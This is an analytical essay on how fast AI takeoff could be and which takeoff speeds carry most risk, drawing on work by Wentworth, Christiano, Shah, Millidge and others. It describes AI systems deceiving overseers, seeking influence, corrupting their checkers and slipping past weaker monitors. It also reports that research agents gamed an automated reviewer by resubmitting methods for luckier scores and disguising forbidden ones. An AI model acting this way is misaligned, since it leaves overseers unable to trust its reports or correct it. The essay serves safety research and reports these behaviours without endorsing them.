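They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort each triple every year, so the ratio is 1. They use 6.5 for the gain in ability from better algorithms, based on data on how ECI scores rise with training compute. Nobody has measured the middle quantity well, but it must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1. This means a model that scores one point higher on the ECI would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

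To see how close AI companies are to that threshold, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Engineers at Anthropic have reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive, up from roughly no gain at the start of the period. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, and total research output rises by less than engineers' productivity because research also needs computing power.

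But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and takeoff depends on the effect of the next point. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be above 17 percent and the loop would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

The threshold is also uncertain, so the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for its conclusion. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort were growing tenfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold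 would rise to about 32 percent.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. According to noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that further gains will take exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress has not accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years.

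METR's findings weaken Naam's claim that progress has not accelerated, at least at Anthropic. Earlier work on public models also weakened it. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But a single new technique can cause that kind of acceleration, so it is weak evidence about the loop. Naam's point about diminishing returns still holds, because a loop can double the pace of research yet be too weak to keep raising it.

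Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce AI that is better than people at everything. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, a task where a computer can often check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. AI might improve quickly in software and mathematics while still needing years of experience to run a company or a laboratory. The takeoff would then look fast to an AI researcher and slow to most other people.

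### A sudden takeoff from a new kind of AI

All of these estimates assume that advanced AI will grow out of today's large language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, rejects that assumption in his 2025 essays "Foom and Doom". He expects language models to stall short of superintelligence and a different kind of AI, with a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's, to replace them. Once such a system does anything impressive, he thinks it might take zero to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes that the same gap would take millions of person-years.

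His argument starts from the idea that human intelligence has a fairly simple core. Language models acquire many of their abilities by imitating what people have written, so they can be useful long before they can work things out for themselves. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, and would look unimpressive until most of the algorithm was in place and little was left to discover. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, which needed a lot of work to match a skilled human but little more to far surpass one. He asks defenders of a smooth takeoff to name an obstacle that would let early versions do impressive things yet keep them below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one himself.

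Greenblatt replies that a weaker and less efficient version would come first. Developers would combine it with language models as soon as it was useful, so its effects would blend into existing trends. He says an early version might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain to learn the same things, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research with a similar system on a huge cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a home computer. He also reads the record in Go differently. Go programs took years to pass through the human range, and he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes about 30 to 300 times more computing power.

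Another critic adds that evolution can only build on changes that are useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful parts. Byrnes accepts that there may be many parts but thinks a machine missing some of them could do no more than language models already can. The critic then asks why the later parts should take so little work if the early ones take so much. Byrnes offers no direct evidence on that point.

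The replies make a sudden takeoff less likely but do not rule it out. The 2026 measurements are about language models, so they are weak evidence about how a different kind of AI would develop. The measurements matter mainly because language models might automate research first, and then language models rather than human researchers could discover the new algorithm.

### From evidence to three probabilities

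One way to reach a figure for each band is to start with the chance that the research loop can sustain itself around the time of AGI, then ask how long takeoff would last if it can and if it cannot. The numbers here are invented, and the starting point is human-level AI:

| | If the loop sustains itself (50%) | If it does not (50%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Intermediate | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
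| Slow | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |

In this estimate, takeoff could still take longer even with a self-sustaining loop, because the loop may run into a bottleneck or people may deliberately slow it down. The 10 percent chance of a fast takeoff without such a loop accounts for Byrnes's scenario. The most disputed input is the chance that the loop sustains itself. If the planner halved it to 25 percent, the overall figures would be 25 percent fast, about 44 percent intermediate and about 31 percent slow, and the probability of a fast takeoff would fall by less than half.

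Few informed people give figures for all three bands, and their starting points differ. In his exchange with Byrnes, Greenblatt expected takeoff to last about six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. In an August 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent.

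Since METR's November report, several forecasters have come to expect faster change. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now expects an AI system that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the project's forecasters see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, had put his median for an automated AI researcher around 2030. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one observed about a 4 percent chance. Christiano, long the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

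The September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others is more tentative. It mentions extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that last months.

These are mostly forecasts of when a milestone will arrive, so they cannot go directly into the table. They still bear on takeoff speed, because a short gap between automating AI research and automating all office work suggests a strong feedback loop. Overall, the evidence supports giving substantial probability to both fast and intermediate takeoff, measured from human-level AI. Existing measurements don't justify a fast-takeoff probability below about 10 percent, which would require confidence that bottlenecks will constrain progress, or above about 80 percent, which would require confidence that they won't.

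Better measurements could narrow that range. The most useful experiment would randomly assign a company's researchers older and newer models and measure how much more they achieve per point of ability. A result well above 15 percent would favor fast takeoff, and one near 5 percent would favor a slower takeoff. Companies could also vary how much computing power each team gets for experiments. If teams with many AI researchers and few chips kept making discoveries, the main argument for a slower takeoff would be much weaker.

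## The case for fast takeoff as the greater danger

One way to choose a scenario is to find where catastrophe is most likely and work there. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the clearest version of this reasoning in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Iterative design means building a system, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. Most engineering works this way, and Wentworth thinks humanity would probably survive advanced AI if AI safety could work this way too. Applied to takeoff speed, the argument runs as follows:

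1. If people can see the faults in AI systems and correct them, they will probably avoid catastrophe.
2. Most catastrophes therefore happen in futures where something prevents people from seeing or correcting the faults.
3. People who want to prevent catastrophe should concentrate on those futures.
4. A fast takeoff is one of them, because the first system to make the leap has to be right on the first try.
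5. Safety work should therefore concentrate on fast takeoff.

Wentworth defends the first four steps but does not make the fifth, which does not follow from them because iterative design can also fail in slower takeoffs. The share of the danger that comes from fast takeoff depends on how often iterative design fails in slower ones.

Suppose iterative design fails in 90 percent of fast takeoffs and 30 percent of slower ones, and that failure is equally deadly at either speed. If fast takeoff is 40 percent likely, the chance of a fast takeoff in which iterative design fails is 36 percent and the chance of a slower one in which it fails is 18 percent, so fast takeoff accounts for two-thirds of the danger. If fast takeoff is 25 percent likely, both chances are 22.5 percent and the danger is evenly split, even though a fast takeoff would still be three times as dangerous as a slower one if it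 happened.

### Why speed adds danger

A faster takeoff shortens the period in which AI can do serious but not yet irreversible harm. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah says that in a gradual takeoff AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before any failed in a way that could cause extinction. He thinks that if misaligned AI does cause extinction, it will almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system trying. But people can catch such a system only if the stage at which AI can attempt deception but not get away with it lasts long enough, and in a two-week takeoff that stage might last only a day.

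A faster takeoff also gives people fewer chances to correct their mistakes. Suppose it takes three months to notice a fault, find its cause, and train and test a corrected system. A four-year takeoff leaves room for sixteen such rounds, a six-month takeoff for two, and a two-week takeoff for none. With fewer rounds, AI changes more from one to the next. If there are only two, each covers half the distance from human-level to far-superhuman AI, so a fix that worked in the first may be useless in the second. AI could shorten the rounds by doing much of the safety research itself, if people had good reason to trust its results.

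Governments act more slowly than engineers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano says the size of the risk will be hard to pin down and precautions may be expensive, so people may not respond until they get a clear warning. Officials would then still have to establish what happened, agree on a remedy and enforce it. If that takes a year, they could finish during an intermediate takeoff, but in a fast one the systems that caused the alarm would be long out of date.

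Christiano points out that anyone trying to root out AI systems that seek influence for themselves needs some advantage in understanding over those systems. A system that can outthink its checkers can avoid detection and might even corrupt them. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the checkers have to be AI too, and they may also seek influence for themselves. The safest checker would probably be a slightly weaker system that people had already tested for a long time.

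Wentworth gives an example of what happens when the gap in understanding is too wide. A medieval lord watches an enemy mix strange ingredients in a hole in the ground. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could test the first claim, but only by making explosives from a recipe he doesn't understand, given to him by an adviser he has no reason to trust.

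After a sudden jump in ability, there may be no system nearly as capable as the new one to check it. In a fast but smooth takeoff there is always such a system, but people will have had little time to find out whether it is trustworthy.

Finally, speed makes a small lead more important. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. In a six-year takeoff, that lead is about 4 percent of the total time. In a two-month takeoff, the leader finishes before the rival starts, and the outcome depends on whether one company's first very capable system is safe. Christiano expects the basic problems to be the same in a fast takeoff, except that they would happen inside an AI laboratory rather than across the world. The leader could also spend its three months on safety, stretching the takeoff from two months to five, without being overtaken. But it would need to know how far ahead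 it was and see a reason to wait, and a fast takeoff gives few warnings that might provide that reason.

The loss of warning, correction and oversight makes a strong case that a fast takeoff would be more dangerous than a slower one. A slower takeoff does have its own dangers, since it gives rival states more years to fight over AI and criminals more years to misuse it. It is harder to say how much more dangerous a fast takeoff would be, because these arguments describe mechanisms without quantifying their effects.

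### Problems that people cannot see

The argument's first step assumes that people in a slower takeoff will see the faults that matter. Wentworth spends most of his essay on reasons they might not, few of which relate to the takeoff's speed.

In one example, the head of a software company worries about errors and starts paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers then write software that fails without reporting an error. The dashboard improves, but customers are no better off, and the product probably gets worse over time because nobody learns about the remaining faults.

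Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works in much the same way. In this widely used training method, people rate an AI's outputs and the AI learns to produce what they rate highly. He grants that it will fix some problems, but thinks it also favors any fault that raters systematically overlook, even in AI that is not very capable. One of the failures he considers most likely is that a company foresees a problem, trains its AI until the problem is no longer visible, and mistakes that for a solution. More time would not help such a company, because it would believe it had nothing left to fix.

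One objection is that organizations hide problems from themselves all the time, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that hidden problems often end in disaster, and that humanity has survived only because twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out the species. That reply is fair for AI capable enough to cause extinction, but it doesn't show how often a hidden fault would be deadly.

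Some faults also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to look for them. In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works perfectly and the plans spread, but people later realize that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI would have told them if they had asked, but testing whether the generator worked would never have prompted the question.

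Wentworth's real-world example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's health in ways that took a long time to appear. No laboratory test would have revealed the harm, because it took decades of exposure across a large population to show. Wentworth notes the objection that human extinction would be much more noticeable, but answers that its immediate cause might be obvious while the conditions that made it possible were not. Lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and a technology with a stronger effect of that kind could leave a society unable to deal with a later threat. He doesn't claim that this exact story is likely. But a problem that takes decades to appear would stay hidden through even a ten-year takeoff, so a slower takeoff helps only with problems that appear sooner.

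Wentworth also says that he would not count fast takeoff among the most robust ways for iterative design to fail, although it is among the most obviously and immediately dangerous. He says the same about an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its overseers. His essay is therefore weak support for concentrating on fast takeoff. It gives at least as much reason to work on hidden problems, whatever the speed of takeoff.

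### Whether people fix causes or symptoms

Shah is more optimistic about slower takeoffs. In the AI Impacts interview, he estimated a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing more about it. His main reason was that takeoff would probably be gradual, so researchers could correct AI systems as problems arose. He expected researchers to fix the causes of a problem instead of patching it and releasing the system again.

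Shah's example was unfairness in AI systems. Once someone noticed it, a great deal of research on fairness followed. He added that companies were right to keep using the systems in the meantime, because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is encouraging about people's willingness to respond, but it is weaker evidence about AI that has reason to hide its faults, since the unfair systems weren't trying to hide theirs. Shah said historical case studies could change his mind about how researchers respond to problems.

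The 90 percent figure covers only AI that pursues its own goals against people, and Shah called it extremely rough. It also reflects his 2019 view that slow takeoff was much more likely than fast. By 2025 he and his co-authors found it plausible that automated research would set off a runaway feedback loop, which weakens the main reason he gave.

Even good correction of mistakes may leave a lot of risk, and a slower takeoff is safe only if people use the time to learn. If companies released forty generations of AI during a slower takeoff, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 33 percent. If developers learned enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total would stay below 2 percent.

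### Slow progress with a sudden end

Christiano expected a slow takeoff but did not think it would be safe. In *What failure looks like*, he describes two ways things could go wrong. He says that fast progress would make these problems worse, but that he is scared even if people have several years.

In one scenario, AI gets very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Police forces use it to reduce reported crimes, which is easier than preventing crime. Companies use it to raise profits, eventually by manipulating their customers and regulators. People notice some of these problems and fix them, but as the world grows more complicated, the fixes also require AI that pursues measurable targets. Many people are getting richer, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Human intentions gradually lose influence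 over what happens, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the other scenario, training produces AI that seeks influence for its own sake. Training might not weed out such a system, because it would perform well as a way to gain influence. For years these systems do useful work and run more and more of the economy and the government. Christiano expects their behavior to change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might start the failures, and each failure would set off others. Even if takeoff had been gradual until then, people would have no chance to correct the mistake afterward.

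In this second scenario, small failures may also not give enough warning. Christiano points out that if people handle small failures well, a medium-sized one may never occur to alarm them. Repeatedly fixing small failures could then leave everyone more confident and more dependent on AI without making the systems any less likely to fail together.

### Problems that people see but cannot stop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a catastrophe that needs neither a jump in ability nor AI systems that coordinate to seize power. It begins by arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, about 60 percent of output goes to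 labor, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy.

If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments no longer depend on people. Companies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. People could try to protect their position through politics, but the companies that gain from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues add that past regimes, however cruel, still needed people, and that societies collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated society might survive without meeting those needs.

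In this scenario, people may understand exactly what is going wrong. They fail because no one with the power to stop it has enough reason to, and anyone who stops falls behind. Making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, since the designers are under the same pressure. This scenario challenges the argument's first step more directly than hidden faults do, because even a fault that everyone can see may go uncorrected.

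A slow takeoff might end in something less terrible than extinction. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a future in which people stay wealthy but lose their influence from one in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. They consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its own future. A funder who cares mainly about preventing deaths would give the milder outcome less weight, and so would attribute more of the total danger to fast takeoff.

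In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts leave out resistance. He criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption wear down institutions until they collapse. He says both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people who lose their jobs or rights would organize, others would organize against them, and countries would adopt AI at different speeds. He finds it implausible that a society would slide toward disaster without serious opposition.

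Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to defeat it. Neither side has shown how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička draws on the history of technology, including how governments and weapons makers shaped each other, and says his analogies are mainly meant to suggest patterns. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but a slower takeoff could still be dangerous. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives, because people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail.

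If popular resistance protects people, it protects them better when they have time to organize. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for elections and mass movements, unlike a two-month one. Jedlička's criticism therefore partly supports the view that a faster takeoff is more dangerous.

### Estimates of risk by takeoff speed

There appears to be no published survey of how likely experts think catastrophe would be in a fast takeoff and in a slower one. The closest substitute is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), based on answers collected in August 2020. Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers contacted, 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

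| Scenario in the survey | Median share of the risk |
|---|---|
| A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 10–12.5% |
| AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically (Christiano's sudden end) | 10–12.5% |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure (Christiano's gradual loss of control) | 10–12.5% |
| A war that AI made possible or worse | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | 10–12.5% |
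| Something else | 20% |

A single hostile AI is the classic fast-takeoff catastrophe, but the typical respondent gave it no more of the risk than the other named scenarios. The middle half of answers ranged from 5 to 20 percent, and at least one person gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine percent had lowered their estimate for this scenario since starting work in the field. The survey's organizers caution that these respondents may have done so because other scenarios now seemed more likely to happen first, not because fast takeoff seemed less plausible.

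These figures are shares of the total risk, so they don't measure how dangerous a fast takeoff would be if it happened. Someone who attributes 12 percent of the risk to fast takeoff must consider it twice as dangerous as the average future if they give it a 6 percent probability, but half as dangerous if they give it 24 percent. The survey did not collect that probability. The scenarios don't divide cleanly by speed either, because a fast takeoff could also lead to war, misuse or a failure of many systems together. The answers are six years old and predate all the measurements of AI speeding up its own research.

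Users of the prediction website Metaculus have estimated how the existential risk from AGI depends on when it arrives, which is different from how it depends on takeoff speed. On a question opened in October 2022 (Metaculus 2022), one set of estimates was 50 percent for arrival between 2025 and 2029, 28 percent for the 2030s, 16 percent for 2040 to 2059 and 15 percent for the rest of the century. In October 2025, the estimate for 2025 to 2029 was 40 percent. Forecasters evidently think an early AGI would be more dangerous, but that might be simply because less safety research would have been done before it arrived.

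Metaculus also asks forecasters how long it will take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent system that can answer questions. In October 2025 the median was about 22 months, with a range from 5 months to 13 years. Forecasters did not estimate the risk for each duration. A useful survey would have the same people estimate the probability of each takeoff speed, defined in months or years, and the risk of catastrophe at each speed. Comparing people who expect a fast takeoff with people who expect a slow one would be a poor substitute, because the two groups probably disagree about many other things that affect the risk.

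### From danger to priorities

Even if most of the risk lies in fast takeoff, work aimed at it may achieve less, because the conditions that make a fast takeoff dangerous also give people less chance to adapt earlier work to the systems that actually appear. Supporters of preparing for a fast takeoff argue that few others will be working on it in time.

The argument from danger is strongest if slower takeoffs are almost completely safe, because work on them could then remove very little risk. Suppose that fast takeoff has a 40 percent probability and a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, while slower takeoffs have a 60 percent probability and a 1 percent risk. Fast takeoff then contributes 20 percentage points to the total risk, and slower takeoffs contribute 0.6. Removing 3 percent of the risk in fast takeoffs would do as much good as removing all of it in slower ones, so fast takeoff would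 be the better target unless work on it were nearly hopeless.

If the risk in slower takeoffs is 15 percent, they contribute 9 points. To match a program that removed a tenth of that risk, work on fast takeoff would have to remove 4.5 percent of the fast-takeoff risk, compared with 0.3 percent in the previous case. Knowing which scenario is more dangerous is then not enough to decide which to prioritize. Wentworth, Christiano, and Kulveit and his co-authors describe routes to catastrophe that give good reason to doubt that the risk in slower takeoffs is as low as 1 percent.

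They also suggest work that would help whether takeoff is fast or slow. A method that reveals faults an AI has learned to hide would be useful in a ten-year takeoff, where a company might otherwise train away the visible signs of a problem and believe it had solved the problem. It could be even more useful in a two-month takeoff, if researchers had finished it beforehand and it still worked on much more capable systems.

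## The case for slower takeoff as the place where work can succeed

In 2022, AI researcher Beren Millidge accepted the premise of Wentworth's essay but reached the opposite conclusion. If iterative design fails, researchers have to solve alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) without ever testing a solution on the systems that matter. Millidge argued that people have hardly ever solved a major scientific problem that way. Without experiments to catch the small errors that enter at every step, a long enough argument ends up no better than a guess. He concluded that most of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures where iteration works, and that most additional effort should go toward making it work.

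Research on whether black holes destroy information is an apparent counterexample, since nobody can experiment on a black hole. Millidge replies that this research extends theories, such as general relativity, that physicists have tested thoroughly elsewhere. Solving alignment this way would require a well-tested mathematical theory of intelligence, and anyone who had one would probably be close to building AGI already. People would also have tested the theory on weaker systems, so it could become unreliable after a sudden jump in ability, just when they needed it.

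A scenario's share of the total chance of survival is no better a guide to priorities than its share of the danger. Suppose fast takeoff has a 40 percent probability and people survive 5 percent of fast takeoffs, while slower takeoff has a 60 percent probability and people survive 60 percent of slower takeoffs. Slower takeoff then accounts for 36 of the 38 percentage points of survival, but people might have most of that chance of survival whatever a safety team does. The case for prioritizing slower takeoff therefore depends on Millidge's further claim that raising the odds of successful iteration is much easier than solving alignment without feedback. He supports this claim with the history of science, but nobody has measured the difference in difficulty.

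His argument also applies more to sudden jumps than to short takeoffs, because in a fast but smooth takeoff researchers can still use results from years of experiments done before it began.

Millidge defends work on safer iteration against the objection that iteration either works or doesn't, and that no one can change which kind of world this is. He replies that nobody knows which kind it is, and that finding out would be valuable in itself. He adds that effort would be useless only if every possible way of making iteration safer failed, which seems unlikely. He suggests building secure simulated environments for testing AI, developing tools that inspect a system's internal workings for signs of deception, removing dangerous material from training data, and collecting good examples of the behavior people want.

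### Tests kept out of training

Wentworth's main worry about iteration is that developers may train away the signs of a fault without fixing it. Millidge compares this to a familiar problem in statistics. If a laboratory tests 20 useless drugs, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one will appear to work is 64 percent. The standard remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so that each useless drug has only a 0.25 percent chance of passing. Millidge similarly proposes that developers examine a model more closely with each round of correction. He also proposes that they reserve some tests and inspection tools that they never train against, and stop the project if a model fails one.

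How developers use a safety test affects how likely a system that passes is to be safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 percent of a company's training runs produce a safe system, and its test passes 90 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones. Of 100 systems, 18 safe ones and 8 unsafe ones pass. If the company uses the test only to decide which systems to discard, a system that passes has a 69 percent chance of being safe. If the company instead trains every system until it passes, the unsafe ones may learn to pass without becoming safe, in which case the chance stays near 20 percent.

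Replacing systems that fail takes time. In this example only 26 percent of systems pass, so the company needs about four attempts on average. If each attempt takes a month, four fit easily into a three-year takeoff but not into a two-month one. A slower takeoff also makes it easier for a company to refuse a bad result, because starting again uses a smaller share of the time available.

Reserved tests have limits even when there is plenty of time. If alignment is too hard for any of the company's methods, every system that passes will still be misaligned. Developers who use each failure to choose their next method also gradually fit their methods to the test, though much less than if they trained on it directly.

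### What early work gains from a slower takeoff

By early 2026, experience with language models had made some researchers more hopeful about iteration. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He does not expect any one model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly.

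Some of the good news would have been hard to discover by theory alone. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could learn human values. Language models then turned out to gain a good understanding of those values from their training text. Researchers now also build "model organisms", experimental setups that bring out a particular fault in a real model, to study the fault and test remedies. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing alignment methods to the point of failure, values model organisms because they let researchers iterate.

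But this experience comes from systems that people can still mostly understand and check. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability. A slower takeoff would let researchers try a method on AI slightly better than people at most tasks, see where it failed, and fix it before anyone built something much stronger.

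Institutions also need time. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They point out that treaties take years to negotiate and political terms last years, and that even very capable AI would not necessarily shorten either by much.

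### AI that does safety research

The greatest potential advantage of a slower takeoff is that people could use roughly human-level AI to make the next systems safe. In the usual plan, once researchers are convinced that one generation of AI is trustworthy, they use it to develop and test safety methods for the next, which is only slightly more capable. They then repeat this with each new generation, and people do less of the research each time.

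A fast takeoff would also have AI researchers, possibly millions of them. But extra researchers can't make a training run finish sooner, so a short takeoff would leave time for only a few experiments that build on one another.

There is now some evidence that AI can do research of this kind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced AI agents that studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reported that the agents did better than human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

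For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and posted the result for the others to build on. The researchers scored each method on three to five public tests, calculating how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it had closed on each. They combined these results so that a method scored zero if it failed to improve the model on even one test. They disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model or train on test questions.

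The researchers also reserved one extra test for each fault and never told the agents about it, much as Millidge had recommended. The agents' leading method improved the model's result on that test for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always improved on the original model's behavior in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. When agents worked on a single public test, their gains did not carry over, which suggests that using several different tests was important.

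On the public tests, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while the average human proposal closed 20 percent. The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the people got only one. The best of 150 results also probably benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason for people to choose the tests, agents to search for promising methods, and people to refine those methods.

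Another experiment was closer to the plan for a slower takeoff, since a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise scores on the same kind of simulated audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate how much the early Opus model's behavior improved in general. The two models are close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The experiment shows that a model under human supervision can help align a slightly more capable one when people have already defined the faults.

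### What the experiments leave open about superhuman AI

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* was later retitled to include the words "well-characterized", which describe the most important limit on its results. The agents worked on faults for which people already had tests. If a superhuman system had faults that no earlier system had, or faults too rare for any test to reveal, the agents might have nothing to improve. The researchers also did not check whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks, as they would have to in a commercial model.

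The pace of the research may not last either. An agent could try many ideas because each took only half an hour of training. Some faults may appear only when an AI has worked on its own for days, and studying them would take far longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

They also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Two-thirds of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and a few disguised a forbidden method to get it past the automated reviewer. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. A superhuman system that wanted to mislead its overseers would be much harder to catch.

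Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, how AI systems that do safety research might lead people into disaster even if they are honest. Before releasing a new system, somebody has to judge how likely it is to be safe. That means deciding what tests on weaker systems show about a stronger one and how to combine many pieces of evidence, and people are often wrong about both. AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. It may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

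Combining evidence is especially risky when it comes from similar AI systems. Suppose five tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but 1 in 10 if they share the same blind spot. People could wrongly treat the tests as independent even if every individual result was correct. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the error, but in alignment a company might discover it only by releasing a dangerous system.

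Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could train AI on research tasks that people can check, then try to predict whether it will do equally well on tasks they can't. Or they could improve supervision itself, for example by breaking a hard judgment into parts that people can assess. Neither approach is ready, but researchers can start on both now. A slower takeoff would give them more systems to try these methods on, though the extra time won't help if they have no way of recognizing mistakes.

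### What people can leave to later AI

If AI is going to do most of the safety research, some work done today may have little value. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to drug discovery. If AI will soon speed it up enormously, a manual search today is useful mainly until that AI arrives, and its results will then be a tiny part of the total. Alignment methods that people develop today for the kinds of faults in Anthropic's study could lose their value in the same way. The AI labor that makes a slower takeoff more hopeful therefore also reduces the value of ordinary early research in that scenario.

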